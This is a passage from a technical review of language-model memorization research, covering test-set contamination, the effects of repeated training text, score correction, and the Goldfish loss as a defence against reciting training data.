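Without held-out questions, a 20-point gain on MuSR would have looked like memorization, though nearly all of it came from practice. On MBPP, memorization did account for most of the gain from exact copies. But these models trained on worked solutions written by a stronger model, which probably taught them more about solving the problems than questions and answers alone would have.

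Practice seems to help much less on new questions when researchers simply mix questions and answers into pretraining text. Bordt and colleagues compared a clean model with a heavily contaminated one that scored over 97 percent on its repeated questions. On 10,000 questions that neither had trained on, the contaminated model scored 42.2 percent and the clean one 41.9 percent. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the contaminated model scored 55.2 percent on held-out questions and the clean one 55.5 percent.

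The effect may differ when test questions are inserted densely into the training of a finished checkpoint. *Train Once, Answer All* also reports a short continued-pretraining run in which answers to one benchmark made up about 1 percent of the training text. Training on ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points. Facts shared by the two benchmarks may explain some of that gain, but practice with similar questions could also have contributed, and could account for several points of the initial rise in the OLMo experiment.

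#### Hubble's test questions

Wei and colleagues randomized the insertions in Hubble and found that a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on questions with no inserted copies was mostly the same as in the standard models, with small gains on PopQA and in some versions of the HellaSwag test. The gains from a single copy therefore came mainly from memorizing particular questions.

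On WinoGrande, training on some questions made the models worse at closely related ones. Each question asks which of two things fits a blank, and has a twin with a slightly different sentence and the opposite answer. One invented pair is "The blanket did not fit in the box because the ___ was too large" and the same sentence ending in "too small". A model that has memorized "blanket" for the first sentence may repeat it for the second. Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair, and the models did worse on its twin than on questions unrelated to the inserted ones.

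The models also failed to transfer the answers to a new format. Some WinoGrande questions appeared in training as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When the test used the other format, accuracy was lower than on unseen questions. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose for questions inserted as multiple choice and tested as completed sentences. In a separate pair of runs, models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions scored at chance level on the originals.

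Because of these results, control questions need to be chosen carefully. If a shuffle puts one WinoGrande question in a repeated group and its twin in the control, the twin's score falls and the effect of repetition looks too large. Ordinary near-copies raise the control score and make the effect look too small. Bordt and colleagues found, for instance, that an ARC-Easy question about a toy boat and a short MMLU question shared the answer that waves transfer energy. Before forming their groups, they removed such overlaps and more than half of the WinoGrande questions, which would be enough to remove one from every pair.

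### Ten experiments in one run

*Train Once, Answer All* combined ten experiments in one 210-billion-token training run of a 1.5B OLMo model to save compute. The experiments included tests of contamination, poisoning, privacy and mathematical reasoning, and together they changed 1.8 percent of the training text.

The contamination experiment reused Bordt and colleagues' questions, with 8,000 repeated 4 times, 5,000 repeated 12 times, 2,000 repeated 36 times, and another 2,000 repeated 144 times. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point and 144 copies by about 19. These gains are far smaller than those in the table above, probably because the run used seven times the Chinchilla-optimal number of training tokens, which gave the model more time to forget.

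Another of the ten experiments reversed the usual design by fixing the intended result and letting the number of exposures vary. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model on certain facts about invented subjects. It then added more paraphrases of those facts if the model's score was below a rising target and fewer if it was above. By the end, the program had inserted 26 million tokens about four texts, and the model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly. Because the number of insertions depended on the model's progress, this design can't replace randomly assigned buckets, but it gives a rough idea of how much text it takes to keep a fact in a model.

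Experiments can validly share a training run only if they don't affect one another. To test this, the researchers took an OLMo checkpoint and briefly continued training with the data for one experiment at a time, at about 1 percent of the text. After each run, they also measured the outcomes of the other experiments, and none changed significantly. The test was fairly demanding for the contamination experiment, because about 1 percent is far more than the 0.05 percent its data made up in the full run. The test could still miss interactions that develop slowly, and the researchers say the method was unsuitable for their experiment on verbatim recall.

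The score on ARC-Challenge rose after training on ARC-Easy, which shows that the test can detect interactions between experiments. Two contamination experiments on similar benchmarks should not share a run, because each could raise the other's control score.

### Correcting a contaminated score

Developers can also use known copies to estimate what a contaminated model would have scored without contamination. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test questions into the training data a known number of times. These "spiked" questions show how a model's loss on a question relates to the chance that the model trained on that question. Developers can then apply that relationship to the rest of the test.

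Their most consistent method estimates two numbers for each question *i*. One is the probability *p*ᵢ that the question was in training, and the other is the probability *c*ᵢ that the model would have answered correctly anyway. If *y*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i c_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\right]$$

A correct answer to a question with *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4 then counts as 0.46 instead of 1.

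Wei and colleagues tested this with the 8B Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. They built simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30 percent of them contaminated, and used the standard model's accuracy as the true score. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Contaminated questions | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
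| 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| 64 or 256 copies, hard questions only | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The method can barely detect questions that were copied only once, but these also distort the score little. Unusually hard contaminated questions are a bigger problem, because performance on the clean questions is a poor guide to how the model would have done on them without contamination. Estimating *p* takes only about ten spiked questions, while estimating *c* takes several hundred. The researchers deliberately don't correct for any benefit from practice, which they regard as part of generalization. They studied only exact copies.

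If having seen a test question in training no longer affects a model's answer, the score needs no correction. Someone whose private messages were in the training data needs a stronger assurance than this, because a different test might still recover the messages.

### Does a vanished effect mean that the text is gone?

*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it does not. Duan, Khona and colleagues tracked sequences on which Pythia 1B and Amber 7B had trained only once, early in training. They chose complex sequences, which compress poorly, and excluded any with a match of 30 or more tokens elsewhere in the training data they searched. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model with 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the 64 tokens that actually came next.

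Between steps 10,000 and 43,000 in Pythia, the number of edits did not rise over time, as it should have if later training gradually erased these sequences. The results also did not spread further apart, which would be expected if later training changed the sequences at random. By step 19,000, the model could reproduce some sequences that it could not reproduce at step 10,000, apparently without another exposure. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring sequences back. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization, and think that later training can hide a memorized sequence without removing it.

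Some of this is expected with greedy decoding, because a tiny change in the weights can flip a close choice between two tokens. In such cases the text was never fully hidden, and its loss would have been low all along. Duan and colleagues propose a loss-based test to find such sequences.

The evidence that a single exposure caused the memorization is weaker. Most of the sequences were not memorized at either of the two early checkpoints compared, and sequences that had left no trace would also show no trend over time. Near-copies are another possible cause. Published examples include a standard blog disclaimer and an automatic message in Spanish from an Ubuntu chat channel. For the chat message, the model's later output included a command for joining the channel that was missing from the training sequence, which suggests that the model had learned other versions of the message. Training a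 twin model without the sequences would show whether they reappear anyway.

These findings are compatible with those of Bordt and colleagues, who measured averages over thousands of questions. A few sequences that stayed memorized would barely change such an average, but they could matter a great deal if they contained someone's address.

Other tests detect traces that an ordinary score misses. In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, the researchers added random noise to the model's numerical representation of some training texts, then used the model's gradients to check for that noise. This worked better than chance for texts the model had seen only once, while a test based on the loss of ordinary text found nothing. Detection was more reliable for texts seen later in training. But the noise made these texts unusual, so ordinary text may leave a weaker trace.

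Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the likelihoods a model assigns to texts correlate with the order in which it trained on them, which supports the same conclusion. The correlation could come mainly from recent texts, so it does not by itself prove that the earliest ones still have an effect. But it shows that a model can retain information about its training data that no test of a single question would reveal.

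### Fixing the interval before the test

The same four copies raised the 1B OLMo model's accuracy by 15 points on an immediate test and by about 0.6 points on a test some 3,500 steps later. Interpreting either gain therefore requires knowing the interval between the last copy and the test. Singh and colleagues tested their Llama models at most 50 steps after each page's last appearance, which is closer to the immediate test.

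The interval should also be the same for every bucket. If *k* copies fall at random over a run of *T* steps, the average distance from the last copy to the end is

$$\frac{T}{k+1}$$

If copies are placed at random through the run, the average gap between a question's last copy and the end of training is 20 percent of the run with 4 copies and 0.7 percent with 144. Researchers can remove this difference by placing the last copy for every bucket at the same step, then continuing training on new text.

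Researchers should report the number of steps and tokens between the last copy and each test, along with the learning rate and weight decay over that interval, because both affect how quickly the model forgets. Testing at several points is especially important when comparing model sizes. If a 7B model forgets six times as slowly as a 1B model, a single test after 3,500 steps could make the 7B model look much better at memorizing even if both had gained equally from the copies.

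## What repeated text does to the rest of the model

Repeating documents in training can make a model worse at predicting text in general, which confounds an experiment on memorization. Suppose a treatment model trains on repeated novels and a control model does not. If memorization lowers the treatment model's loss on one of those novels by 0.50, but general damage raises it by 0.08, comparing the two models gives an effect of only 0.42.

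A control bucket inside the treatment model largely avoids this error, because the damage affects the control texts too. But the result then comes from a damaged model, and an undamaged one might memorize differently.

The damage depends on how much of the training text is repeated and on the number of copies. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* has the most detailed measurements. In the worst case, repeating a tenth of the training text did as much damage as taking away a third of the model's computation.

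### More copies of fewer documents

The researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on deduplicated educational web pages. In each run with repetition, 90 percent of the tokens came from documents used once. The other 10 percent came from a separate pool of documents, each used *R* times at random points. They varied *R* between runs, up to 20,000, and measured the loss on about 150 million tokens of held-out text.

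If *T* is the total number of training tokens, *f* the repeated share and *D* the number of tokens in the pool, then

$$f\,T = R \times D$$

If the repeated share of training tokens is fixed, more copies of each document therefore mean a smaller pool of distinct text to repeat. The 344M model trained on 6.88 billion tokens (20 per parameter), of which 688 million were repeated. With 10 copies of each document, the pool holds 68.8 million tokens. With 155 copies it holds 4.4 million, and with 1,000 copies it holds fewer than 0.7 million.

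Held-out loss peaked at an intermediate number of copies, at 1.0 to 4.2 percent above the loss of a run without repetition. The 344M model did worst with about 155 copies, and the 34M model did worst with about 1,400 copies of a 50,000-token pool. The peaks were often broad. With far more copies, the increase in loss shrank but usually did not disappear.

An increase of a few percent sounds small. To show what it costs, the researchers fitted a curve to six runs without repetition, one for each model size:

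$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^5 \times C^{-0.317}$$

Here *L* is the held-out loss and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Solving for *C* gives the computation a clean run would need to match a damaged run's loss. For the worst run of the 344M model, this is about 67 percent of the computation that run used. The curve is so flat at this point that a loss increase of under 3 percent is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, about 10 percent of the computation would have been lost, so most of the damage goes beyond wasted training.

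#### Does the damage grow with model size?

Measured in computation, repetition did more damage to the larger model. The worst repeat count was equivalent to losing 19 percent of the computation for the 34M model and 33 percent for the 344M model. The trend reverses in plain loss. On the fitted curve, these figures correspond to increases in loss of about 0.17 for the 34M model and 0.08 for the 344M model. The larger model is on a flatter part of the curve, where closing even a smaller gap in loss takes more computation. Plain loss is the more useful unit for memorization research because most studies use it to measure counterfactual memorization.

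The researchers regard the intermediate peak as the robust finding and the computation figures as rough estimates. They fitted a three-parameter curve to six points, ran each configuration once, and trained the 344M model for only one length of time. They also did not tune the learning rate for each model size.

Their formula for the most damaging number of copies needs even more caution:

$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10} \times N^{-0.96}$$

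*N* is the number of parameters. The formula gives about 7 copies for an 8B model and 0.9 for a 70B model, which is impossible. The researchers note that it breaks down for very large models. Another problem is that embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers, make up 85 percent of the parameters in the 34M model but 51 percent in the 344M model. The largest model is ten times the size of the smallest with embeddings and 34 times without them, so the exponent depends a lot on whether *N* includes them.

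### The earlier result

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the peak. Its main comparison also drew 10 percent of the training tokens from a repeated pool. Repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times reduced the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to about that of a model half its size.

However, they trained every model on 100 billion tokens. That is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800M model and 10,000 for a 10M model, so smaller models were also trained for longer relative to their size. The 2026 study scales the training tokens with the model and measures damage in computation instead of parameters. It confirms the peak, and its numbers are easier to relate to how developers plan training runs today.

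Hernandez and colleagues explain with simple arithmetic why a model might sacrifice general ability. Suppose an 800M model has a loss of 2.0 and a 400M model has a loss of 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly below 2.0, and training minimizes the average, so it favors the exchange. A tiny pool takes little capacity to memorize, and a large pool with few copies is hard to memorize at all, so the damage should be greatest in between. In their experiments, it peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

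### A peak in ordinary regression

The 2026 study reproduces the peak in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each answer depends on many inputs, but the regression can use only some of them, so part of every answer is unpredictable.

In ordinary data, these unpredictable parts differ from example to example and mostly cancel out. Copies of one example all have the same unpredictable part, so they pull the fitted weights in the same direction. If the matrices *A* and *B* summarize the visible inputs of the unique and the repeated examples, and each repeated example occurs *r* times, the expected test error is

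$$1 + \text{tr}\left[(A + rB)^{-1}(A + r^2B)(A + rB)^{-1}\right]$$

in units of the unpredictable variance. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The *r*² is the effect of copying, since *r* independent examples would contribute only *r*.

A small example, not from the paper, shows how the peak arises. It has 100 visible inputs and 10,000 training examples, a tenth of which are repeats. The errors are approximate.

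| Repeated examples | Copies of each | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.02 |

One example with 1,000 copies dominates the fit, but it can distort only one of the 100 directions in which the weights can move. A hundred examples with 10 copies each could distort all 100 directions, but each example is repeated too few times to do much harm. Ten examples with 100 copies each cause the largest error because there are enough examples, and enough copies of each, to do more damage.

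The researchers' simulations match the formula, which confirms the algebra but not that language models work this way. The regression has no training order, learning rate or forgetting, all of which affect memorization in real models. But the regression does show that the peak can occur without anything specific to language models.

### Larger models and the cost of repetition

Several papers from 2026 measure how the cost of repetition changes with model size, and at first sight they disagree. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for as many as 16 epochs. In the simplest version of their law, repetition adds a penalty to the loss:

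$$\text{penalty} = P \times (R-1) \times \frac{N}{U}$$

*R* is the number of epochs, *U* is the number of unique tokens, and *P* is a constant fitted to the data. If a model doubles in size but trains on the same text for the same number of epochs, the penalty doubles.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found nearly the same relationship and used it to explain the conflicting reports. The trend with size depends on what an experiment holds fixed:

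| Held fixed | What Chai and Xiong found on web text |
|---|---|
| Unique tokens | The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127M model to about 4 for a 2B model |
| Unique tokens per parameter | The best number of epochs stayed near 4 |
| Total tokens per parameter, with half the tokens from text repeated 8 times | Repetition raised the loss of a 1.2B model by a third less than that of a 45M model |

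In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal when repeated specialist text replaced web pages. The best number of repetitions fell as models grew if the number of training tokens was fixed, but rose slightly if the number of tokens per parameter was fixed.

A memorization experiment that trains models of several sizes on the same documents for the same number of steps resembles the case with fixed unique tokens. Larger models could therefore suffer more general damage at the same number of exposures, which would make it harder to compare how much they memorize. But these results come from training from scratch. In continued pretraining, the model has already trained on a large amount of other text, and nobody has shown that the ratio of parameters to unique tokens also predicts the damage in that setting.

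The formulas also assume that the whole dataset repeats. When Chai and Xiong repeated only part of it, the full formula, scaled by the repeated share, overestimated the damage about fourfold. Their fit for partial repetition implies that the damage is roughly proportional to the repeated share when the number of copies and total tokens stay the same. Repeating a third of the data, the share estimated for the Llama experiment, would then do nearly four times as much damage as repeating a tenth. Repeating 0.08 percent, as in Hubble, should do almost none.

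The kind of text also matters, but it is unclear how. Li and colleagues found that models benefited from more repetitions of the kinds of text on which they reached a lower loss, and that mathematics did best at about five repetitions. But Chai and Xiong found that code, the most predictable of their seven sources, degraded fastest. One group mixed each source with web pages and the other trained on each source alone, which may explain the difference. A number of copies that is safe for novels may therefore be too many for code.

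### When a small pilot misleads

Researchers often try a design on a small scale before paying for the full run. If they shorten the run but keep the same supply of special text, that text repeats less often. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can distort the result.

One study looked for the mixture of Wikipedia articles and web pages that gives the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia collection had 117 million tokens, and the full training run used 3.74 billion. For a 1.17B model, the best mixture was 15 percent Wikipedia, so the model went through the collection about 4.8 times. In a pilot one-sixteenth as long, with the same collection, training on Wikipedia alone gave the best result. Even with no web pages, the pilot went through the collection only twice, which was too few times for the harm from heavy repetition to appear.

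The remedy is to shrink the collection along with the run. If both are smaller by a factor of *S* and *h* is the proportion of Wikipedia text, the number of repetitions stays the same:

$$\frac{(T/S) \times h}{U/S} = \frac{T \times h}{U}$$

With this correction, the pilot's recommendation was within 10 percentage points of the best mixture, compared with 85 points without it. The method failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters and did best with about 24 repetitions in the full run. Zhou and colleagues think the shrunken collection left this model with too little unique text to learn from.

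The same problem arises in a memorization experiment. Suppose a full run has 10 billion tokens and includes 100 copies of each of 1,000 documents, which are 1,000 tokens long. Repeated text then makes up 1 percent of the tokens. In a pilot with 1 billion tokens and the same documents and copies, it makes up 10 percent. Cutting the copies to 10 restores the 1 percent share but changes the exposure count under study. Using only 100 documents with 100 copies each preserves both the share and the exposure count, but widens the confidence intervals.

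No version of the pilot can match the full experiment in every way, because the pilot's copies are also closer together. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 100M-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics text, mixed with different amounts of web text. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 cycles when each cycle had 0.85 billion tokens in total, and after about 175 when each had 1.6 billion. Zuo and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the wider spacing between repetitions, but the longer cycles also contained more web text, so repeated text made up a smaller share of the training data.

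Chai and Xiong changed only the order of the training data. Training on each part many times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. By comparison, repeating half the data eight times in their 1.2B model raised loss by about 0.02 in total. A pilot that places the copies too close together can therefore overstate the damage, even with the right number of copies and the right share of repeated data.

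### What can stay fixed

Every run obeys the same accounting, where *F* is the number of fresh tokens:

$$T = F + R \times D$$

If *R* increases, at least one of the other three quantities has to change. Each choice answers a different question.

| How to make room for more copies | What stays fixed | Question the comparison can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | Pool and fresh text | Does it help or hurt to keep training on the same documents? |
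| Shrink the pool | Total tokens and repeated share | Is it worse to concentrate the repeated tokens on fewer documents? |
| Remove fresh text | Total tokens and pool | What does it cost to use repeats instead of new text? |

All three comparisons change something besides the number of copies. In the first, the model with more copies also gets more updates. In the second, that model trains on fewer repeated documents, so the researchers should choose the smaller pool at random from the larger one. In the third, repeated text makes up a larger share of its training data, which itself harms the model.

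Assigning text to buckets at random avoids the choice for comparisons within a run, because any general damage to the model affects every bucket. Researchers still face it when they compare runs, for example one with up to 16 copies and another with up to 256.

Two runs can match on all the totals and still differ in how the repeats are distributed. Chai and Xiong compared a run that drew half its tokens from text seen twice with one that drew a third from text seen four times. Both runs had the same numbers of total tokens, unique tokens and extra exposures. The second run's loss was slightly higher, by 0.004 bits per byte, in all 18 paired comparisons.

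### Controls with the same number of tokens

The most useful extra run is a matched-token control. It starts from the same checkpoint as the treatment run and uses the same number of tokens, batch size and learning-rate schedule, but fresh text replaces the repeated copies. The fresh text should be the same kind as the repeated text. If web pages replace repeated novels, the comparison also measures the effect of training on web pages instead of novels.

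The treatment model needs to be compared with a control model as well as the original checkpoint, because any further training can change a model. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) tested whether continued pretraining on short, popular Twitter posts harms a model, and ran controls with the same token budget and training recipe. On RULER, a test of handling long texts, the model trained on these posts scored 71.0, compared with 89.7 for a control trained on longer, less popular posts. Another control, trained on randomly chosen posts, also became clearly worse than the original model, so without the controls the researchers could have blamed short, popular posts for harm that randomly chosen posts also cause.

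With both models and a set of held-out texts, researchers can separate memorization from general damage by difference-in-differences, with the two models in place of two points in time:

$$\left[Y_{\text{treat}}(\text{repeated}) - Y_{\text{control}}(\text{repeated})\right] - \left[Y_{\text{treat}}(\text{held out}) - Y_{\text{control}}(\text{held out})\right]$$

*Y* is the average log-likelihood per token, and the control run must not include either the repeated or the held-out documents. In the novels example, the treatment model predicts the repeated text better than the control model does by 0.42 and the held-out text worse by 0.08. The estimate is therefore 0.42 − (−0.08) = 0.50, which equals the true effect of memorization if the damage is the same for both sets of texts and training on one novel does not help with another.

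### Checking general ability

Loss on held-out novels is a poor measure of general damage if the model also learned something about novels from the repeated ones. Researchers should therefore also measure both models' loss on unrelated text, at the same checkpoint as the memorization test. A difference between the models means little unless it exceeds the normal variation between runs, so the two runs in each pair should use the same random seed, and ideally there should be several pairs.

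Repeated text can seriously damage a model's ability to copy with little change in its average loss. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row. When 3 percent of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of copies, the models' held-out loss was like that of a model at most 15 percent smaller. On the copying test, they did as badly as models with as little as a third of the parameters.

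Damage to copying could distort a memorization test. A prompt usually contains names and phrases that recur in the continuation, and a model with undamaged copying can predict these without having memorized anything. In a very small model trained on data that was 10 percent repeated text, this ability nearly vanished for some words. After "Pot", the control model gave the ending of "Potters" a probability of over 97 percent the last three times the name occurred. The model trained on repeated text gave it less than 4 percent. A copying test would reveal such a problem and takes minutes to run.

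If the checks find damage, stronger weight decay may reduce it. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, increasing weight decay tenfold cut the repetition penalty by about 70 percent, although it raised the loss of models trained for a single epoch. But Bordt and colleagues found that stronger weight decay also speeds up forgetting, so it would change the memorization the experiment is supposed to measure. Reducing the share of repeated text is safer. Adding fresh text does this without changing the repeated documents or the number of copies, but it also spaces the copies further apart and lengthens the run, so the matched-token control has to be equally long.

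## Testing the Goldfish loss under heavy repetition

Researchers also use repeated text to test methods for reducing memorization. They train one model normally and another with the method, repeat the same documents in both training runs, and compare how much of the text each model can reproduce. Several groups have tested the Goldfish loss this way. It leaves some of the tokens in every text out of the loss calculation.

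In these tests, the Goldfish loss nearly always stopped models from reciting long passages, even after they had trained on 100 identical copies. It appears to work less well when the copies differ slightly. A model trained with it still learns most of what a text contains.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed training on all but about one in *k* tokens:

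$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

*G*ᵢ is 0 if token *i* is masked and 1 otherwise, and |*G*| is the number of unmasked tokens. The model still uses the masked tokens as input when predicting later ones, but the loss doesn't train it to produce them. To reproduce the passage, it has to predict each masked token correctly, and after a wrong prediction its output usually diverges from the original text.

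The protection depends on how often those guesses are right. With *k* = 4, a 50-token passage has about 12 masked tokens. Suppose the model produces each of the other 38 correctly with probability 0.999 and guesses each masked one with probability *q*. The chance of an exact match is then 0.999³⁸ × *q*¹²:

| Guess rate *q* | Chance of matching all 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 0.7 | 1.3% |
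| 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 52% |
| No masked tokens | 95% |

Hans and colleagues use a guess rate of 0.95 in their example with 256 tokens and *k* = 3, where the chance of a match falls from 77 to 1 percent. At the same guess rate, the model would still reproduce the 50-token passage in full about half the time. The guess rate should be much lower for unfamiliar prose. The small Pythia control model that Huang and colleagues trained predicted only about a quarter of the tokens in memorized passages. But 0.95 may be realistic for boilerplate or text the model already knows.

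### Why the mask has to stay the same

If training drew a new random mask each time a text appeared, repetition would eventually reveal every token. The chance that a token is masked in all *R* exposures is

$$(1/k)^R$$

If the Goldfish loss drops each token with probability 1/*k*, independently at each exposure, then with *k* = 4 the chance that a given token is dropped every time is 0.4 percent after four exposures. After six, there is a 99 percent chance that the model has been trained to predict every token of a 50-token passage at least once.

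Hans and colleagues use a hash, a function that turns the preceding *h* tokens into a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. The loss excludes the next token if the number is below 1/*k*, so an identical passage gets the same mask wherever it appears, except that the mask may differ on its first *h* tokens, whose hashes depend partly on the text before the passage.

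The choice of *h* is a compromise. With *h* = 7, the model might never learn that "Power" completes "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the mask depends on the preceding seven tokens and could hide "Power" every time. A large *h* avoids this problem but makes the mask more sensitive to small changes in the text. Hans and colleagues chose 13, since sequences that long rarely recur except in copied text.

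### One hundred passes over 100 articles

In their most extreme test, Hans and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on only 100 Wikipedia articles, each about 2,000 tokens long. The model reproduced 84 of the articles when trained with the ordinary loss and none when trained with the Goldfish loss at *k* = 4. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true reproduction rate of up to about 4 percent, but the difference between the two losses is far too large to be due to chance.

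According to *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, the prompts were 1,998 tokens long. That leaves at most 50 tokens of each article for the model to reproduce, as in the later experiment by Singh and colleagues.

The test is extreme mainly in the number of identical copies. If masked tokens stay hidden for 100 exposures, they should stay hidden for 6 or 16, so the result probably carries over to exact copies in ordinary training. It is much weaker evidence about near-copies or much larger models, which the test did not include. The 84 percent figure does not indicate how much an unprotected model would normally memorize, because ordinary training rarely repeats a text 100 times with so little other text in between.

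### Two thousand sequences in a larger corpus

In a milder test, Hans and colleagues trained 1.1B-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens. Most of the data was web pages, but it included 2,000 Wikipedia sequences, each repeated 50 times at random points. The sequences were 1,024 to 2,048 tokens long, so the repeated text made up between 0.5 and 1 percent of the training tokens. They also trained a control model on web pages only.

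With *k* = 3 or 4, the models' ROUGE-L scores on the repeated sequences mostly overlapped with those of the control model. With a hashed mask and *k* = 4, 81 percent of the first errors in recitation came at a masked token, although only about a quarter of all tokens were masked. This is good evidence that the masking caused the recitation to fail.

Under the theory, random masks should have failed, because over 50 exposures the model would have trained on each token about 37 times. Yet Hans and colleagues describe memorization with random masks as only slightly worse than with the other masks at the same *k*. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training less often on each token, or from the noise that random masks add.

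With *k* = 4, the Goldfish loss lets the model learn from only three-quarters of the tokens it reads, and its loss on other text falls more slowly than with standard training. The model caught up when Hans and colleagues gave it 26.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) tested the same models and found the same trade-off, with a smaller *k* reducing memorization more but making general predictions worse.

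### What exact matching misses

A model that can't recite a text may still have learned most of it. In the 100-epoch test, Hans and colleagues also used BERTScore to measure how close the output was in meaning to the original text. The model trained with the Goldfish loss scored 75 percent, compared with 5 percent for the original Llama and 97 percent for the model trained with the ordinary loss. The exact-match score doesn't show the difference between the Goldfish model and the original Llama, because both scored zero.

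If a model trained with the Goldfish loss replaces a masked word with a synonym and then continues correctly, its output would fail an exact-match test but could still infringe copyright or reveal something private. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that the closest near-matches in models' output had nearly the same meaning as the originals.

Hans and colleagues used membership inference to test how much the models retained, comparing the 2,000 repeated sequences with 2,000 held-out ones from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of repeated sequences that each test identified while mislabeling 0.1 percent of the held-out ones as repeated.

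| Test | Ordinary loss | Goldfish, *k* = 4 | Goldfish, *k* = 3 | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's loss | 97.6% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Loss adjusted for how well the text compresses | 99.8% | 88.5% | 69.5% | 0.1% |

The Goldfish loss seems to offer substantial protection in the first test, but most of the repeated sequences were still easy to recognize in the second. This is unsurprising, since the model trained on most of their tokens 50 times.

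An attacker can also try several guesses for each masked token. Hans and colleagues simulated this with beam search, which tracks several of the most probable continuations at once. With 30 continuations, the *k* = 3 model still resisted extraction, but models with larger *k* revealed noticeably more training text than under greedy decoding.

### The rerun at 70 and 405 billion parameters

Hans and colleagues left open whether the Goldfish loss would work in much larger models. Singh and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tested this by repeating their Llama experiment on Wikipedia with *k* = 2 and *h* = 13. Memorization in the 70B models, which had reached 47 and 67 percent after six exposures, fell to about the level of the control pages. In the 405B model, memorization still rose slightly with repetition.

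Singh and colleagues think that the 405B model had already memorized the masked tokens during its original pretraining, which did not mask them. This is plausible, because the model could complete more than 10 percent of the control pages and may have been one or two tokens short of completing others. With *k* = 2, any particular missing token has an even chance of being unmasked, in which case further training could teach it to the model.

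If so, the rise shows only that the Goldfish loss was applied too late, not that it failed to hide tokens. But there was just one trial at 405B, so chance could also explain a small rise. Repeating the test on newly written documents would rule out prior exposure.

Masking half the tokens is also a drastic setting because it roughly halves the number of tokens the model learns from. A comparison with ordinary training therefore mixes the effect of hiding particular tokens with the effect of training on fewer tokens. A third run with random masks at the same rate would separate the two effects.

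### Masking only 2 percent

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, the ETH Zurich group tested a much lighter version of the Goldfish loss on its book excerpts, setting both *k* and *h* to 50 so that training skipped only 2 percent of tokens. They prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens generated with the original text. After 128 exposures, the 8B model trained with the ordinary loss had a ROUGE-L above 0.95 on most excerpts. With the Goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4.

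That is a large reduction, but a score near 0.4 would still be well above the 0.18 for unrelated texts. Scores also continued to rise with model size and the number of exposures. General performance did not suffer noticeably. The 8B model trained with the Goldfish loss predicted Wikipedia text slightly better, but this could be chance because there was only one run of each kind.

Such a light mask works only for long passages. If the hash behaves like a random draw, the chance that a passage contains no masked token at all is (1 − 1/*k*) raised to the power of its length:

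| Passage length | *k* = 4 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 6% | 82% |
| 50 tokens | less than 0.001% | 36% |
| 500 tokens | almost zero | 0.004% |

With *k* = 50, a ten-token phone number would usually have no masked tokens, and a third of 50-token passages would have none either. This setting may suit a developer worried about a model reproducing whole pages of novels, but it offers little protection for short private details. A test on 500-token continuations would not reveal this weakness.

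### Apertus

*Apertus* used the same setting for its 8B and 70B models, which were trained on 15 trillion tokens, and kept an unexposed set of Gutenberg excerpts as a control. On 500-token continuations, the 70B model's average ROUGE-L was 0.178 for the control excerpts and 0.188 for excerpts it had seen 128 times.

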